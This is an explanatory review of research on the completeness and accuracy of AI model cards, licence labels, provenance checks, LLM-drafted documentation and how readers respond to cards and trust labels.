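Kadasi and colleagues had people read the cards of 500 sentiment analysis models, and also ran the models. About 85% of the cards had no information on intended uses, and 99% had none on out-of-scope uses. Readers could not interpret the output of 23% of the models, which return answers such as "LABEL_0" and "LABEL_1" with no key to which one means "positive".

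Kadasi and colleagues then wanted to check the performance scores on the cards. About 60% of the cards gave no score, and about another 14% of the models dropped out because their makers had used a different measure or the model failed to run. That left roughly a quarter of the 500 models. Almost none of the makers had described their test data well enough for anyone to repeat the test, so the researchers could not check the scores directly. Instead, they ran the models on three standard datasets of tweets, Amazon reviews and financial text.

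About 88% of the models scored lower on these datasets than their cards had reported for a different dataset. This does not show that 88% of makers "overstate" their models' performance, as the paper concludes, because a model can score 0.90 on film reviews and 0.60 on tweets, and a card that reports the 0.90 is still correct. Some of the comparisons were also unfair. One of the paper's examples of a popular model that performs poorly is made for German text but was tested on English tweets. It ranked 12th in downloads and 266th on the easier examples from the tweet dataset.

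Kadasi and colleagues also collected 1,000 new comments from Reddit forums about ten Asian countries and had four students label them. The F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1, combines how often a model's labels are right with how many of the real cases it finds. The average F1 score given in the cards was 0.74, but on the Reddit comments it was 0.41. Random guessing would score about 0.33 if the three answers were equally common, so 0.41 is very poor.

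However, the gap exaggerates the problem. The 0.74 covers only models whose makers published a score, while the 0.41 appears to cover all of them. The four students also often disagreed about the right label (agreement was 0.46, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance), so even an excellent model would have lost marks. The experiment shows that a score on a card is a bad guide to how the model will do on a different kind of text, but it doesn't show that makers invented their scores.

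The rank correlation between a card's completeness and the model's performance was also low, at most 0.23, so a detailed card is only weak evidence of a good model.

### Checking benchmark scores

A fairer check is for someone else to run the same model on the same benchmark (a standard test), but this rarely happens. In *Evaluation Cards*, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) collected about 102,000 published results for 5,816 models. For 98.2% of the model-benchmark pairs, only one party had reported a result.

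Where more than one party had reported a score, the scores differed by more than the researchers' 5% threshold in 7.2% of the combinations. Among 181 groups of results in which several organisations had reported the same measure, the share was 51.9%. The paper gives more attention to the higher figure, although it comes from a very small part of the record.

A difference of this size does not show that anybody lied, because one tester may have worded the questions differently, allowed longer answers or used another "temperature", a setting that controls how random a model's output is. Some differences will also be due to chance, which the threshold does not account for. To find the cause, a reader needs the test settings, but at least one essential setting was missing from 96.5% of the results. In the 180 cases Reuel and colleagues compared, where both a developer and an outsider had reported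 a score, the developers gave none of the basic settings and the outsiders gave 16.6% of them. Some of the missing settings may be in papers that the database did not capture.

Comparisons with rival models can be even harder to interpret. When developers copy a rival's score from another report, an apparent difference between the two models may come from how they were tested. *The novelty exposed* (2026) reviewed 40 technical reports, the long papers that developers publish about their open-weight language models. Developers copied some or all of their rivals' scores from other reports in 22 of the 40, and retested the rivals under the same conditions in only eight. Eight reports included a third-party evaluation.

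Other numbers on cards have errors too. Of more than two million models on Hugging Face, only 2,422 had an entry for carbon emissions from training, and *Hugging Carbon* (2026) found many of these values inconsistent or wrong. Some errors on cards begin in the makers' own files. *Automatic Model Card Generation Using an LLM* (2026) cites BLOOM, an open language model whose configuration file gives a vocabulary of 250,880 entries, while its paper gives 250,680.

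### Licences and training data

Licences are easier to check at scale, because software can compare the label on a card with the model's files and the labels on its training data. But many makers provide no licence label. *Towards Imputation of Pre-Trained Language Model Metadata using Semantic Fingerprinting* (2026) found licence information for 128,157 models and none for another 188,976.

Those who do choose a licence often pick a permissive one such as MIT or Apache-2.0. These licences let people use, change and share a model freely, but anyone who passes it on must include the licence text and the copyright notice. Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues (2026), in *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain*, searched for both in the files of 4,077 models with permissive labels. The full licence text was missing from 95.8%, and only 3.2% had both. Among applications on GitHub with the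 same kinds of label, 74.2% had both.

Of these labels, 95.8% lack the text that sets out the terms for using the model, so users have less legal protection than the label suggests. That doesn't make the labels false, since the makers presumably do want to let others use their models.

A model's licence label can also conflict with the terms of its training data. *Don't Trust the Label* (Jewitt, Li and colleagues, 2026) discusses all-MiniLM-L6-v2, a small language model that 1,656 GitHub applications use. Its label is Apache-2.0, and its makers list 21 training datasets. Nine of those have no licence, so their creators keep all rights by default. Another three have share-alike licences, which require anything derived from the data to keep the same terms.

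The researchers then traced 232,270 chains, each running from a dataset to a model trained on it, then to an application that uses the model. In 37.5% of the chains where all three had a licence, at least one type of licence disappeared along the way. Share-alike terms reached the application in only 4.7% of the chains that started with them. The group's earlier study, *From Hugging Face to GitHub* (Jewitt, Li and colleagues, 2025), had a similar result for the first step alone. Only 3.9% of share-alike datasets led to a model with the same type of licence.

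Whether such a label is wrong depends partly on the law. American courts decide case by case whether training on copyrighted material is fair use, and they have reached different results. If no permission was needed, the dataset's terms may not bind the model's maker. The MIT licence on Books3, a dataset of 196,640 books from a pirate library, was much more clearly wrong, because the rights holders had never given permission.

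These findings cover only makers who disclose their training data, and just 7.1% of models on Hugging Face list any training datasets in their metadata. The other models' labels look just as reliable, but outsiders have no list of datasets to check them against, so they can't tell whether the makers followed the datasets' licences.

### Does the card name the right base model?

Most new models are adapted from an existing one, called the "base model". A card's metadata has a field for the base model, but the field is optional and Hugging Face does not verify it. The study *Unsupervised Model Tree Heritage Recovery* (2024) used a language model to search the cards of more than 800,000 models for information about their origins. About 60% of the models had no card or a card with no useful information. The researchers then read 500 cards by hand and estimated that even among the cards with some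 useful information, fewer than half named the model's direct parent.

Many of these cards named the original ancestor instead, which is true but can mislead. If one developer adapts Meta's Llama and a second developer adapts the result, a card for the second developer's model that mentions only Llama leaves out the first developer's changes, including any faults those changes introduced.

Researchers can now check such statements against the model itself. Adapting a model usually changes its weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, only a little, so the adapted model's weights still resemble its parent's. Bin Adil and Aamir (2026), in *modelDNA*, built a tool that compares samples of the weights. It found the correct parent for all 13 models in their main test and made no false matches in 107 wrong pairings. The test was small, and the tool cannot detect when a model learned by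 imitating another's answers, because the two share no weights. *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (2025) instead compares the models' outputs, and tests this method on more than 600 models from Hugging Face.

These checks matter because developers sometimes misstate where a model came from. In June 2024, Llama3-V turned out to be largely a copy of another team's model, MiniCPM-Llama3-V 2.5. Other cases remain in dispute. In July 2025, an anonymous group reported that patterns in the weights of Huawei's Pangu Pro MoE correlated at 0.927 with those of Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B, compared with about 0.3 to 0.7 for unrelated models. Huawei denied deriving its model from Alibaba's.

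Bin Adil and Aamir point out that such cases were found only because someone with the right skills happened to investigate. They have mapped the ancestry of 55 models so far, far too few to estimate how many cards name the wrong parent model.

### When the maker does not know

A short or general card may still be honest. A student who adapts BERT to sort customer complaints did not choose BERT's training data and probably lacks the resources to test the model on many groups of people. A warning that the new model may share BERT's biases could be all the student can truthfully write. To write more, the student would have to run new tests or make something up. The smile detector's missing results by skin type were an honest gap of this kind.

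Reuel and colleagues accept that people may leave out details of a test by choice or because they never recorded them. Bin Adil and Aamir are similarly cautious, and their tool never treats a missing base model as a false statement.

But many makers leave out facts they know. Someone who trains a model knows which data they used, yet about 68% of the cards that Kadasi and colleagues read had nothing about training data. Makers also know which model they started from and whether they ran any tests. They may have left these things out because they were busy or expected nobody to read the card, so such a gap doesn't prove they were hiding something.

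A study could separate ignorance from concealment more directly by searching for the missing information in the maker's other documents. Bhat and colleagues found that 45 of their 132 documents linked to an academic paper without summarising it. They usually counted such information as missing, since users of a model should not have to read a research paper to find it. That is reasonable for measuring how useful a card is, but it overstates how secretive some makers are. *ES-Trace* (2026) is better suited to telling ignorance from concealment. It rates the cards of code-writing models on 20 aspects of ethical sourcing, then checks how much more information can be found by following the card's references. If a fact is missing from the card but appears in the maker's own paper, the maker knew it, and if the card links to that paper, the maker was probably not trying to hide it.

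Researchers could also test whether makers leave out bad results on purpose by running every model on the same set of common benchmarks, including those missing from its card. If makers skip benchmarks for lack of time, the missing scores should be about as good as the published ones, so consistently worse scores would mean that some makers had probably seen them and left them out. The researchers would need to allow for benchmarks that makers reasonably skip because they do not suit the model, such as a mathematics test for a translation model.

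Hugging Face keeps old versions of each card, so researchers could also look for weaknesses that a maker disclosed and later removed from the card. The earlier disclosure would show that the maker knew about the weakness. The maker might have fixed the problem, but researchers could check the repository's history to see whether the model's files had changed since the disclosure.

A blank on a card can mean that the maker didn't test, doesn't know, chose not to disclose, or never reached the question. The form could make these easier to tell apart by offering "not tested", "not known" and "not disclosed" as separate answers. "Not tested" would then be a factual claim, and test results that predate the card would show it to be false.

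## Why are the sections on limitations left blank, and can software fill them in?

People who write model cards find the section on limitations difficult. For its *User Studies* in 2022, Hugging Face asked eight people to rank the sections of a card by how easy they were to write. They ranked the sections on uses and on limitations and risks as the hardest. But when the same people ranked which sections they read first, the one on bias, risks and limitations came second.

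The survey had only eight respondents, and only two were machine learning engineers (the others included a lawyer, an executive assistant and a research intern). It also doesn't show why the section is hard to fill in. The work may take too long, or makers may not know their models' weaknesses. They may see no reward for admitting faults, fear legal trouble, or be using a template that doesn't suit them. Several of these reasons could apply to the same maker, but each calls for a different remedy. A tool that saves time won't help much if the maker knows about a fault and would rather not publish it.

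### Effort and lack of knowledge

Bhat and colleagues argue that teams often neglect documentation because other concerns seem more urgent, such as getting a product to market quickly. They cite a study of 45 practitioners at 28 organisations that identified documentation as one of the biggest challenges in building products that use machine learning.

But writing time can't be the whole explanation. Among popular cards in the 2022 data, limitations sections were slightly shorter than training sections, yet makers filled in far fewer of them. Most of the work is probably finding out what to write. A maker can describe the training from the code, but has to test the model on unfamiliar data to learn where it fails.

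If so, makers who test their models should also write more about risks. Chakraborti, Prestoza and colleagues (2024), in *Responsible AI in Open Ecosystems*, checked this on Hugging Face. They took 700,072 models from June 2024 and kept the 7,093 that were ready to use and had full information on their size and training data. (The abstract gives 7,903, which seems to be a misprint.) Of these models, 23.2% reported an evaluation and 7.9% documented risks.

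A model with an evaluation had about 2.5 times the odds of having its risks documented, compared with a similar model without one. The paper calls this "149.2% more likely", but that figure is the increase in odds, not in probability. If a model without an evaluation had a 6% chance of having its risks documented, a similar model with one would have about a 14% chance.

This fits the idea that testing gives makers something to write about. But the link with carbon reporting was even stronger, as models whose cards reported emissions from training had almost nine times the odds of documenting risks. A model's carbon footprint reveals nothing about its weaknesses, so the pattern is probably partly due to some makers filling in more of every form. The estimate for carbon reporting is rough because only about 2% of the models reported emissions.

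Even makers who run tests may not think of the harms that matter. *The AI Model Risk Catalog* (2025) compared the risks described in Hugging Face model cards in July 2024 with a list of risks from researchers and a database of real incidents. It concluded that developers and researchers both miss some harms that occur in practice, although the incident database may partly reflect what journalists choose to cover. One likely reason is that the data scientists who build a model often have little contact with the teams that use it, as Bhat and colleagues point out.

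### Rewards and legal caution

Chakraborti and colleagues also studied 789 models from the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of language models by their average score on six benchmarks. Hugging Face ran it from May 2023 to June 2024. Models with higher scores were less likely to have documented risks, with 53% lower odds for each increase of one standard deviation in the score (a typical difference between entries).

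Leaderboards rank models by score and don't reward candid cards, so we would expect this result if makers respond to rewards. The evidence is weak, though, because only 8.7% of leaderboard models (about 70 of the 789) documented risks, and the researchers used these few cases to estimate the effects of 24 factors. A single team with several high-scoring models and poor cards could have shifted the result. The researchers also treated repeated submissions of a model as a possible sign of competitiveness, and found no clear relationship between these and documentation.

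Admitting faults does not always stop a model from becoming popular, either. Wu and colleagues give the example of the image generator Stable Diffusion v1-4, whose card covers misuse, out-of-scope uses, limitations and bias. Such admissions probably hurt a well-known developer less than an unknown one, so this example is weak evidence about the incentives of a student uploading a first model.

Some blanks seem to be deliberate. *Automatic Model Card Generation Using an LLM* cites interviews by Nunes and colleagues, who found that developers were selective about which ethical issues they documented. The developers might have left out issues that they considered irrelevant or preferred not to admit.

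Legal caution is the explanation with the least direct evidence. It could also either discourage or encourage disclosure, because a lawyer might advise a company not to put a known fault in writing, or to warn users so that they carry the responsibility. The disclaimers on many popular cards seem to follow the second kind of advice, but the people who wrote them may never have spoken to a lawyer.

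Chakraborti and colleagues found that companies on the leaderboard had about 81% lower odds of documenting risks, after allowing for team size and other factors. In the larger sample, there was no clear difference between companies and other developers. The researchers had thought that companies might assess risks more thoroughly, to limit their liability. Models for medicine and finance were also no more likely to document risks than other models, even though mistakes in those fields can do serious harm. If fear of liability strongly affected what makers write, the effect should probably be visible in those fields.

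### Templates that don't fit

Hugging Face's model card template divides the writing among three roles, but Chakraborti and colleagues found that about 87% of 456,545 ready-to-use models came from individual accounts. They suggest telling small teams which parts of the template matter most. Larger teams documented risks more often, although they have more people to do the work.

Some fields suit only certain kinds of model. *Automatic Model Card Generation Using an LLM* examined 48 long cards from the 1,000 most popular models on Hugging Face, with no more than one from each organisation. The researchers used a language model to rearrange the text under the headings of the 2018 template, plus two new ones. Of the 48 cards, 45 had nothing on decision thresholds. A smile detector needs a threshold to turn a score into a yes or no, but a chatbot has no obvious equivalent.

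A poor fit can't explain every gap, however. In the same sample, 44 cards had no results for combinations of groups, such as older men, though many of these models could have been tested that way. But only three cards had no caveats, so makers of many different kinds of model can find something to write about limitations, at least if they are willing to write a card of 1,000 words or more.

### Prompting makers while they work

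Bhat and colleagues built a tool called DocML to remind makers of the neglected sections while they are still working. It adds a panel to JupyterLab, a program data scientists use to write and run code alongside their notes. The panel lists the sections of a model card, explains each one when the user points at its title, and links to good examples. It also connects sections to the code they describe and warns users about empty sections when they export the card.

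The researchers tested DocML with 16 people who had all shared a model before. Eight used the tool and eight worked without it. Each person spent about 20 minutes choosing between two models and improving a poor model card, then another 20 minutes building a new model and updating the card.

Three of the eight people in the DocML group added something about ethics, compared with none of the eight in the other group. One described the sensitive data that the model used and how it might affect two groups of people. The other two recorded that the model used race and ethnicity.

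This is encouraging, but chance could easily explain it. If three of the 16 were going to mention ethics anyway, there was a 10% chance that all three would end up in the DocML group. A technical fault also kept one of the three from using DocML until the end of the second task. Without that person, the result is two out of seven.

DocML did not help people find mistakes. The card the researchers supplied did not match the code in three places, so each group of eight could have made 24 corrections. The DocML group made nine and the other group made ten.

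The researchers had also told everyone about model cards beforehand, so both groups had a recent reminder. They acknowledge that the experiment could not show how well prompts work in everyday use. A data scientist who sees the same panel every day for a year may learn to ignore it.

### What software can measure

Software has been most successful at filling in the section on environmental impact. *What's documented in AI?* found that only 639 of the 32,111 model cards on Hugging Face in October 2022 had this section, and that model-building tools had written 542 of those sections (84.8%). A training program can estimate emissions from the energy it uses, so the maker needs no extra time or knowledge. However, *Hugging Carbon* found that emissions figures can still be wrong.

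Emissions, the number of parameters, file size and the score on a named benchmark are computed fields, meaning that anybody who follows the same procedure should get roughly the same answer. Other fields need judgement, because people with the same evidence could reasonably disagree about which uses are out of scope or which risks are serious enough to mention.

Many useful entries need both calculation and human judgment. The error rate for older men in the smile detector's card is simple to calculate, but somebody first had to decide to compare people by age and gender, and find photographs with those labels. Somebody also had to judge afterward whether the error rate was high enough to justify a warning.

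Google's Model Card Toolkit, released in 2020, focuses on the parts of a model card that software can compute. It can copy statistics and test results from a developer's code directly into the card. When Bhat and colleagues searched GitHub about two years later, they found only one project that had used the toolkit to produce a model card. They suspect that few people adopted it because it offers little help with intentions, concerns and ethics, which a person still has to write about.

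Software can also fill in the sections that need judgement, but this has mostly produced boilerplate. After its survey, Hugging Face collected the limitations and bias text from existing cards and grouped it by type of model. Its card-writing tool then offered this text as a starting point for new cards, with a default version if the user did not specify a type. Hugging Face reports that this increased the number of cards. But text from another model's card can't reveal faults specific to the new model.

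*RiskRAG* (2025) reports that only 14% of model cards mention risks, and that 96% of those copy their text from a small set of cards. The copying may not come from Hugging Face's tool, because developers who adapt an existing model often copy its card too.

Other tools add only the heading. Chakraborti and colleagues found a heading about risks in 21.6% of ready-to-use models, but about nine in ten of those sections were empty or automatically generated, which left only 2.2% of models with a risk section written by the maker.

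### How language models draft a card

Language models can write text that is specific to a model, provided they have something to base it on. The usual procedure has three steps:

1. Collect the model's paper, code and configuration files, and find the passages that are relevant to each field.
2. Ask a language model to answer each field from those passages and to cite its source.
3. Check each answer against the sources, and remove anything they do not support.

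*MetaGAI* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) used a thorough version of this approach to write reference cards for 2,541 models and datasets. Software split the documents into short passages and scored each passage's relevance to each field from 0 to 4. Three small language models then independently drafted every field, with a supporting quotation and a confidence level. A larger model compared the three drafts with the original text, discarded unsupported statements and merged the rest.

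MCGenie, the drafting tool in *Automatic Model Card Generation Using an LLM*, is simpler. It gives all the files to one language model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, and tells it to use only those files and to write "Insufficient information" where they have no answer. The researchers tested it on the 48 popular models described above. They removed each model's existing card, had MCGenie write a new one from the remaining files and any published paper, and compared the two cards.

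Of the 48 drafts, 26 had no incorrect section. The other 22 had one to three each, for a total of about 31, or roughly 2% of all sections. In about 60% of the errors, the draft did not match the source it cited, for example on the size of a dataset. About 23% were guesses that no source supported. The rest mostly involved citations that the checkers could not confirm.

These error rates are uncertain because language models did the checking and the researchers did not confirm the results by hand. One of the two main checkers, Gemini 2.5 Pro, had also written the drafts and may have been less likely to notice its own mistakes. The checkers also saw only the files that each draft cited, so they could not detect when a draft left out a bad result from another file.

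The table shows how many of the 48 cards had nothing in selected sections. The first column of figures is for the makers' own cards, and the second is for the drafts.

| Section | Blank in makers' cards | Blank in drafts |
|---|---|---|
| Preparation of the test data | 36 | 20 |
| Preparation of the training data | 20 | 7 |
| Out-of-scope uses | 19 | 16 |
| Ethical considerations | 13 | 15 |
| Licence | 14 | 25 |
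| Training datasets | 3 | 17 |
| Caveats | 3 | 12 |
| Recommendations | 3 | 11 |

MCGenie was good at finding technical details that makers had put in a paper but not on the card, such as how they had cleaned their data. It did worse on caveats. For at least nine models, the maker had written caveats on the original card but MCGenie found none in the other files. It may have overlooked some, but in many cases the maker had probably written them only on the original card. Many licences and training datasets also seem to have been recorded only there.

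Drafts also depend heavily on published papers. Even among these popular models, only 26 of the 48 had a paper. When the researchers withheld the papers for those 26, MCGenie left the ethical considerations blank in 18 and the recommendations blank in 20. It would have even less material for a student's model, which has no paper and little code.

### Where the drafts go wrong

The same researchers manually checked their other tool, which rearranges existing cards. They had instructed it not to add anything, but it added or distorted information in 10.2% of sections overall and in 31% of the sections on ethical considerations and intended users. It often copied the template's instructions into the ethics section as if they were the answer. For one card, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, it made up broad claims about safety practices.

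That tool used a model from January 2025, and newer models probably make fewer mistakes of this kind. But it is a bad sign that the errors were concentrated in ethics, where they are hardest to spot. Anyone can check a dataset's size against the paper, whereas a general statement about a developer's commitment to safety looks plausible on almost any card.

Zhang and colleagues found a similar weakness when they tested ten language models on writing cards from papers alone. They measured completeness as the share of the fields filled in on the reference card that the model also filled in. The models averaged above 0.7 for explicit information such as model details and performance, but below 0.5 for ethics and maintenance.

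The best of the ten, Alibaba's Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct, filled in 79% of the model card fields and 70% of the dataset card fields. Other language models gave its model cards 4.5 out of 5 for faithfulness to their sources. Its main problem was therefore leaving out information rather than making it up.

Zhang and colleagues also compared the three drafts behind each reference card. The drafts were very similar on ethical considerations because the three models had mostly found no evidence and had written similar placeholder text. Running several models and trusting whatever they agree on would therefore work badly for this section.

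These results improve on earlier work, but the basic problem remains. Liu, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Automatic Generation of Model and Data Cards*, had people rate 50 sets of cards. Cards written by Claude 3 Opus, the best language model they tested, scored 7.28 for completeness, compared with 1.92 for cards written by people, but slightly lower for accuracy (6.56 against 6.66). They warned that if a paper overstates a model's quality, the generated card may repeat the overstatement, even in its answer about limitations.

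### Can a draft reveal a fault that its sources omit?

A drafting tool that follows its instructions can report only what its sources contain or imply. Suppose a smile detector works badly on older men, but its maker never tested for this. The paper and the code will not mention the problem, so the correct entry is "Insufficient information". A better language model would not help, because the fact isn't in any of the files.

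Current tests of drafting tools can't detect this kind of gap. Zhang and colleagues' reference cards are also based on public documents, so a draft loses no marks for omitting a fault that those documents don't mention. A draft could therefore omit the model's worst fault and still score 100% for completeness.

Software can sometimes find a problem by comparing sources. The published paper on Whisper, OpenAI's speech recognition model, describes an input with 80 frequency channels, but the configuration file for one version specifies 128. MCGenie repeated the paper's figure. A tool that looked for such conflicts could have warned anyone downloading that version that the paper did not match it.

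A drafting tool can also use sources beyond the model's own documents. *RiskRAG* drafts risk reports using about 450,000 model cards and 600 real incidents, so it can mention harms that the maker didn't know to look for. But an incident involving a similar model shows only that the fault is possible, and someone still has to test whether this model has it.

The most reliable way to add a fault that a model card leaves out is to run new tests. An AI agent could download a model, test it on data the maker never used, and record where it failed. The drafting studies did not attempt this. Such tests would let software fill in part of the limitations section from the results, but a person would still have to decide which groups and situations to test and which failures users need to know about.

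The best option is probably to combine this with DocML's approach, by testing the model during development and asking the maker about the results. A maker can more easily answer "This model is wrong about 14% of the older men it labels as smiling. Who should not use it?" than fill in an empty box headed "Limitations". Combining the two would also save the maker effort and supply missing knowledge, but it would not give the maker a reason to publish a bad result. To get candid cards, a site would therefore have to run the tests itself and display the results whether or not the maker liked them.

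## Do readers use the cards, and do the cards change what they do?

Good documentation could lead more people to download a model, help professionals choose and use models more wisely, or help the public understand the AI products they use. Success at one of these is weak evidence of success at the others, because a model can be popular and still be wrong for many of its users, and a person can understand a warning without acting on it.

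### Do better cards lead to more downloads?

*What's documented in AI?* includes an experiment on whether a better card makes a model more popular. The researchers took 42 models created in 2021 or 2022 from the 5,000 most-downloaded on Hugging Face. Each had either no card or one of at most 100 words. One of the researchers, a Hugging Face employee, wrote a detailed card for each model. The new cards took about 40 minutes each to write and averaged almost 600 words.

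The researchers uploaded 26 of the cards in the week of 7 November 2022 and the other 16 a week later. They compared each model's average weekly downloads in the three weeks before its upload and the three weeks after. As controls, they also tracked 92 similar models whose cards they didn't change.

Downloads rise and fall for many reasons unrelated to cards, so the researchers needed controls. They used difference-in-differences, which subtracts the change in downloads for the controls from the change for the models with new cards. If downloads rose by 10% for the models with new cards and by 6% for the controls, the estimated effect of the cards would be 4 percentage points. The researchers also divided each model's downloads by its own earlier average, so that a few very popular models would not dominate the result.

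In the first batch, downloads rose by 2.2% for the models with new cards and by 2.4% for the controls, so the cards had no visible effect. In the second batch, downloads rose by 29.0% (95% interval 10.6% to 47.5%) for the models with new cards and did not change significantly for the controls. The difference between the two groups was also statistically significant (p = 0.01).

The researchers suggest that fewer people were downloading models over Thanksgiving, which may have hidden an effect in the first batch. This is unconvincing, because Thanksgiving fell on 24 November, within three weeks of both uploads. A holiday would also have reduced downloads of the controls, and difference-in-differences removes that kind of shared change.

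The gap between the batches is at least as likely to be due to chance. The second batch had 16 models, so a single model whose downloads tripled for an unrelated reason would add 12.5 percentage points to the batch's average increase. Across all 42 models, the average rise was about 12%, almost all of it from the second batch. Detailed cards may well increase downloads, but someone would need to repeat the experiment with many more models to be sure.

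Even a clear increase would not show that anybody had chosen better, because a detailed card might attract users by explaining how to run the model, even if it left out the limitations. The researchers did not test the parts of the card separately.

A card that discloses a model's weaknesses should also lead some people to reject the model. If a shop owner whose camera produces dim images reads that a model fails in poor light and picks a different one, the card has helped the owner but reduced the model's downloads. To measure whether cards improve people's choices, researchers could give people a task and several models, vary the cards, and test each person's chosen model on that task. No published experiment appears to have done this.

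### Do datasheets help engineers notice problems?

*Understanding and Intervening in Machine Learning Ethics* (Boyd, 2020) reports the best experiment on professional readers, which tested whether a datasheet helps engineers notice ethical problems in data they have not seen before. The study also appeared as a journal article in 2021.

Boyd recruited 23 people who worked with machine learning or were studying it, and gave them the same fictional assignment. A national chain of jewellery shops wanted software that could find faces in its security footage, then recognise repeat offenders and spot suspicious behaviour. The participants received 171 photographs of faces as a sample of the training data. Boyd had deliberately made the sample unbalanced, so that about 71% of the photographs showed men and 89% showed white people.

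Eleven of the engineers, chosen at random, also received a datasheet. It disclosed that the photographs came from a website whose users were mostly white and male, and that the people pictured might not have agreed to publication. All the engineers worked for about 25 minutes while thinking aloud. Boyd then interviewed them with increasingly direct questions, ending with whether they had noticed any ethical or legal issues.

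| When the engineer first raised an ethical problem | With a datasheet (11 people) | Without (12 people) |
|---|---|---|
| While working, unprompted | 7 | 4 |
| In the interview, before the direct question | 1 | 3 |
| After the direct question | 2 | 5 |
| Never | 1 | 0 |

Of the engineers with a datasheet, 64% raised a problem unprompted, compared with 33% of those without one. With so few people, a gap at least this large would appear about 22% of the time even if datasheets made no difference. The recordings provide some further support for an effect, since four of the seven datasheet users who raised a problem first did so while reading the datasheet.

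Ten of the 11 people who had the datasheet read at least part of it without encouragement. Three of them opened it, remarked on its length and closed it, but came back when they had questions about the data. The one person who never read it was the only person in the study who never mentioned an ethical problem.

Some of the useful passages were purely technical. For example, one engineer began to worry about racial bias while reading how the photographs had been selected. Another skipped through the early answers, joking that confidentiality was Boyd's job, then reached a question about whether anyone had analysed the dataset's impact on the people in it. The answer was no, and the engineer said, "now I'm starting to feel uncomfortable". An honest "no" can therefore be useful, and a blank would probably have been easier to ignore.

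The engineers' plans were the study's closest measure of a change in behaviour, though nobody had to carry them out. Four engineers considered replacing the dataset, and all four had the datasheet. A split like that would happen by chance about 4% of the time, but it is only one of many comparisons Boyd could have drawn from the interviews. One engineer without a datasheet considered stopping the project altogether.

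Asking the engineers about ethics also worked well. Eight people without a datasheet had raised no problems while working. All eight named one during the interview, five of them only after being asked directly. Answering one question takes much less work than filling in a form with more than fifty. But engineers can only answer with what they already know or suspect, whereas they can learn from a datasheet where the photographs came from.

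The engineers in the study may have been more alert than usual for two reasons. The study took place in July 2020, during the protests over the killing of George Floyd, when race and policing were constantly in the news. Boyd also wrote the datasheet knowing what was wrong with the data, so it was far more complete than most dataset cards on Hugging Face. The experiment therefore tests the effect of a good datasheet rather than a typical one.

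### Can analysts understand a model card?

Many people who use models have no training in machine learning. For *Interactive Model Cards* (2022), Crisan, Drouhard and colleagues interviewed 20 of them, including business analysts and a finance director, for an hour each. Each participant first read a standard card for a sentiment analysis model on Hugging Face.

Almost half could not correctly explain what the model did. Four thought it sorted text in some general way and did not realise that its answers would be "positive" or "negative", and one mistook the training dataset for the model. Three of those who answered correctly were not confident. Part of the trouble was that the model was adapted from another, and the information was split between two cards. Many other cards on Hugging Face probably cause the same confusion, since most new models there are adaptations.

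The analysts then tried an interactive card that Crisan and colleagues had built. It began with a short plain-language summary. Users could type in their own sentences to see how the model classified them, or compare its performance on text about different groups of people. A warning appeared if a group was too small to give a reliable figure.

Of the 20 analysts, 18 found this card easier to read and understand, and 15 said they would use it in their daily work. But there was no control group, and everyone had spent time on the standard card before watching a demonstration of the new one, so practice may explain some of the improvement. The analysts only gave opinions, and nobody tested whether they made better decisions.

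The new design helped much less with the ethical content. Only four analysts said that its examples on sensitive topics could stimulate discussion. One asked how they were supposed to know which uses were unintended. Another had thought "bias" was a technical term about how closely a model fits its training data, unrelated to discrimination. People in Hugging Face's small survey wanted to read about bias, risks and limitations, but that doesn't mean they could use those sections.

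Crisan and colleagues had earlier interviewed ten experts, who all doubted that a non-expert would understand a standard card or know how to act on it. The card described its training data as "fairly neutral", and one expert asked what that meant. Another called such boilerplate a "cop-out", because readers learn that there is bias somewhere but not where.

### Do labels make the public trust AI more?

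No experiment appears to have tested the "AI nutrition facts" labels that some software companies now put on their products. Researchers have tested how the public responds to simpler labels, such as certification seals and traffic-light ratings, and the results for seals conflict.

In *Beyond Black Boxes*, De Almeida, Glaum and colleagues (2026) ran three experiments with a seal certifying an AI system as trustworthy. The seal increased people's trust in the system and their intention to use it, and a version that listed the principles behind the certification had a larger effect. After seeing a system with a seal, people also had less trust in systems without one. The first experiment had 128 participants, recruited through social media and direct messages.

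*Formal verification for robo-advisors* (Tausch, Wischnewski and colleagues, 2025), a larger study, found that neither a certificate nor a mathematical proof made much difference to people's trust in an AI adviser or to the amount they invested. The 520 participants imagined investing an inheritance through an adviser. Some had an AI adviser with no quality assurance, some had one that a reliable agency had certified, and some had one with a mathematical proof that it would respect their investment preferences, which is much stronger evidence than a certificate. Their trust changed substantially when they heard afterwards whether the investment had succeeded or failed.

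Both studies may be right. Tausch and colleagues discuss the idea that a label increases trust only up to a point, so it makes little difference for a product people already trust enough. They also cite a 2024 experiment that found no effect from AI certification labels.

A label can improve people's impressions without telling them anything relevant. In *The impact of labeling automotive AI as "trustworthy" or "reliable"*, Dorsch and Deroy (2024) had 478 people read guidelines for either "trustworthy" or "reliable" AI in cars. The choice of word made no significant difference to how people judged three specific scenarios, but the "trustworthy" group expected the technology to be easier to use and saw it as more benevolent. Calling a car's AI trustworthy doesn't make it easier to use, so the word seems to have created a generally favourable impression.

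People do respond to a label's content if it can be negative as well as positive. Pfeuffer (2026), in *The Impact of AI Trustworthiness Labels on the Perception of AI Products*, showed fictional smart fridges and voice assistants to 100 people. Some of the products had a traffic-light label, modelled on Europe's Nutri-Score food label, that rated how trustworthy the AI was. The higher the rating, the more people trusted the product, the more they intended to use it and the more they thought it was worth.

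People rated products without a label about the same as products whose label showed a middling rating. If that holds in real shops, the maker of an untrustworthy product would do better to leave a voluntary label off. Pfeuffer also made up the ratings for the study, and participants could not check them, so a false rating would presumably have been as persuasive as a true one.

The topics on a label, and not only its ratings, can influence readers. Fischer, Wischnewski and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the Communication Gap*, interviewed people about AI labels that resembled energy-efficiency labels, and found that the labels nudged them towards caring more about sustainability. The interviewees disagreed about whether companies should be allowed to certify themselves. Fischer and colleagues recruited them through social media and acknowledge that this probably attracted people already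 interested in AI labels.

Research on food suggests that a simple rating may change people's choices more than a list of facts does. Holland and colleagues cited consumer surveys in support of their dataset label, but those surveys relied on people to describe their own behaviour accurately. In the randomised trial *Nutrition Info and Other Front-of-Package Labels and Simulated Food and Beverage Purchases*, 5,636 people shopped in a simulated store. Labels giving nutrition information helped people identify the healthier products but did not lead to healthier purchases than labels that only marked healthy products. Labels that rated every food on a scale from least to most healthy did improve purchases.

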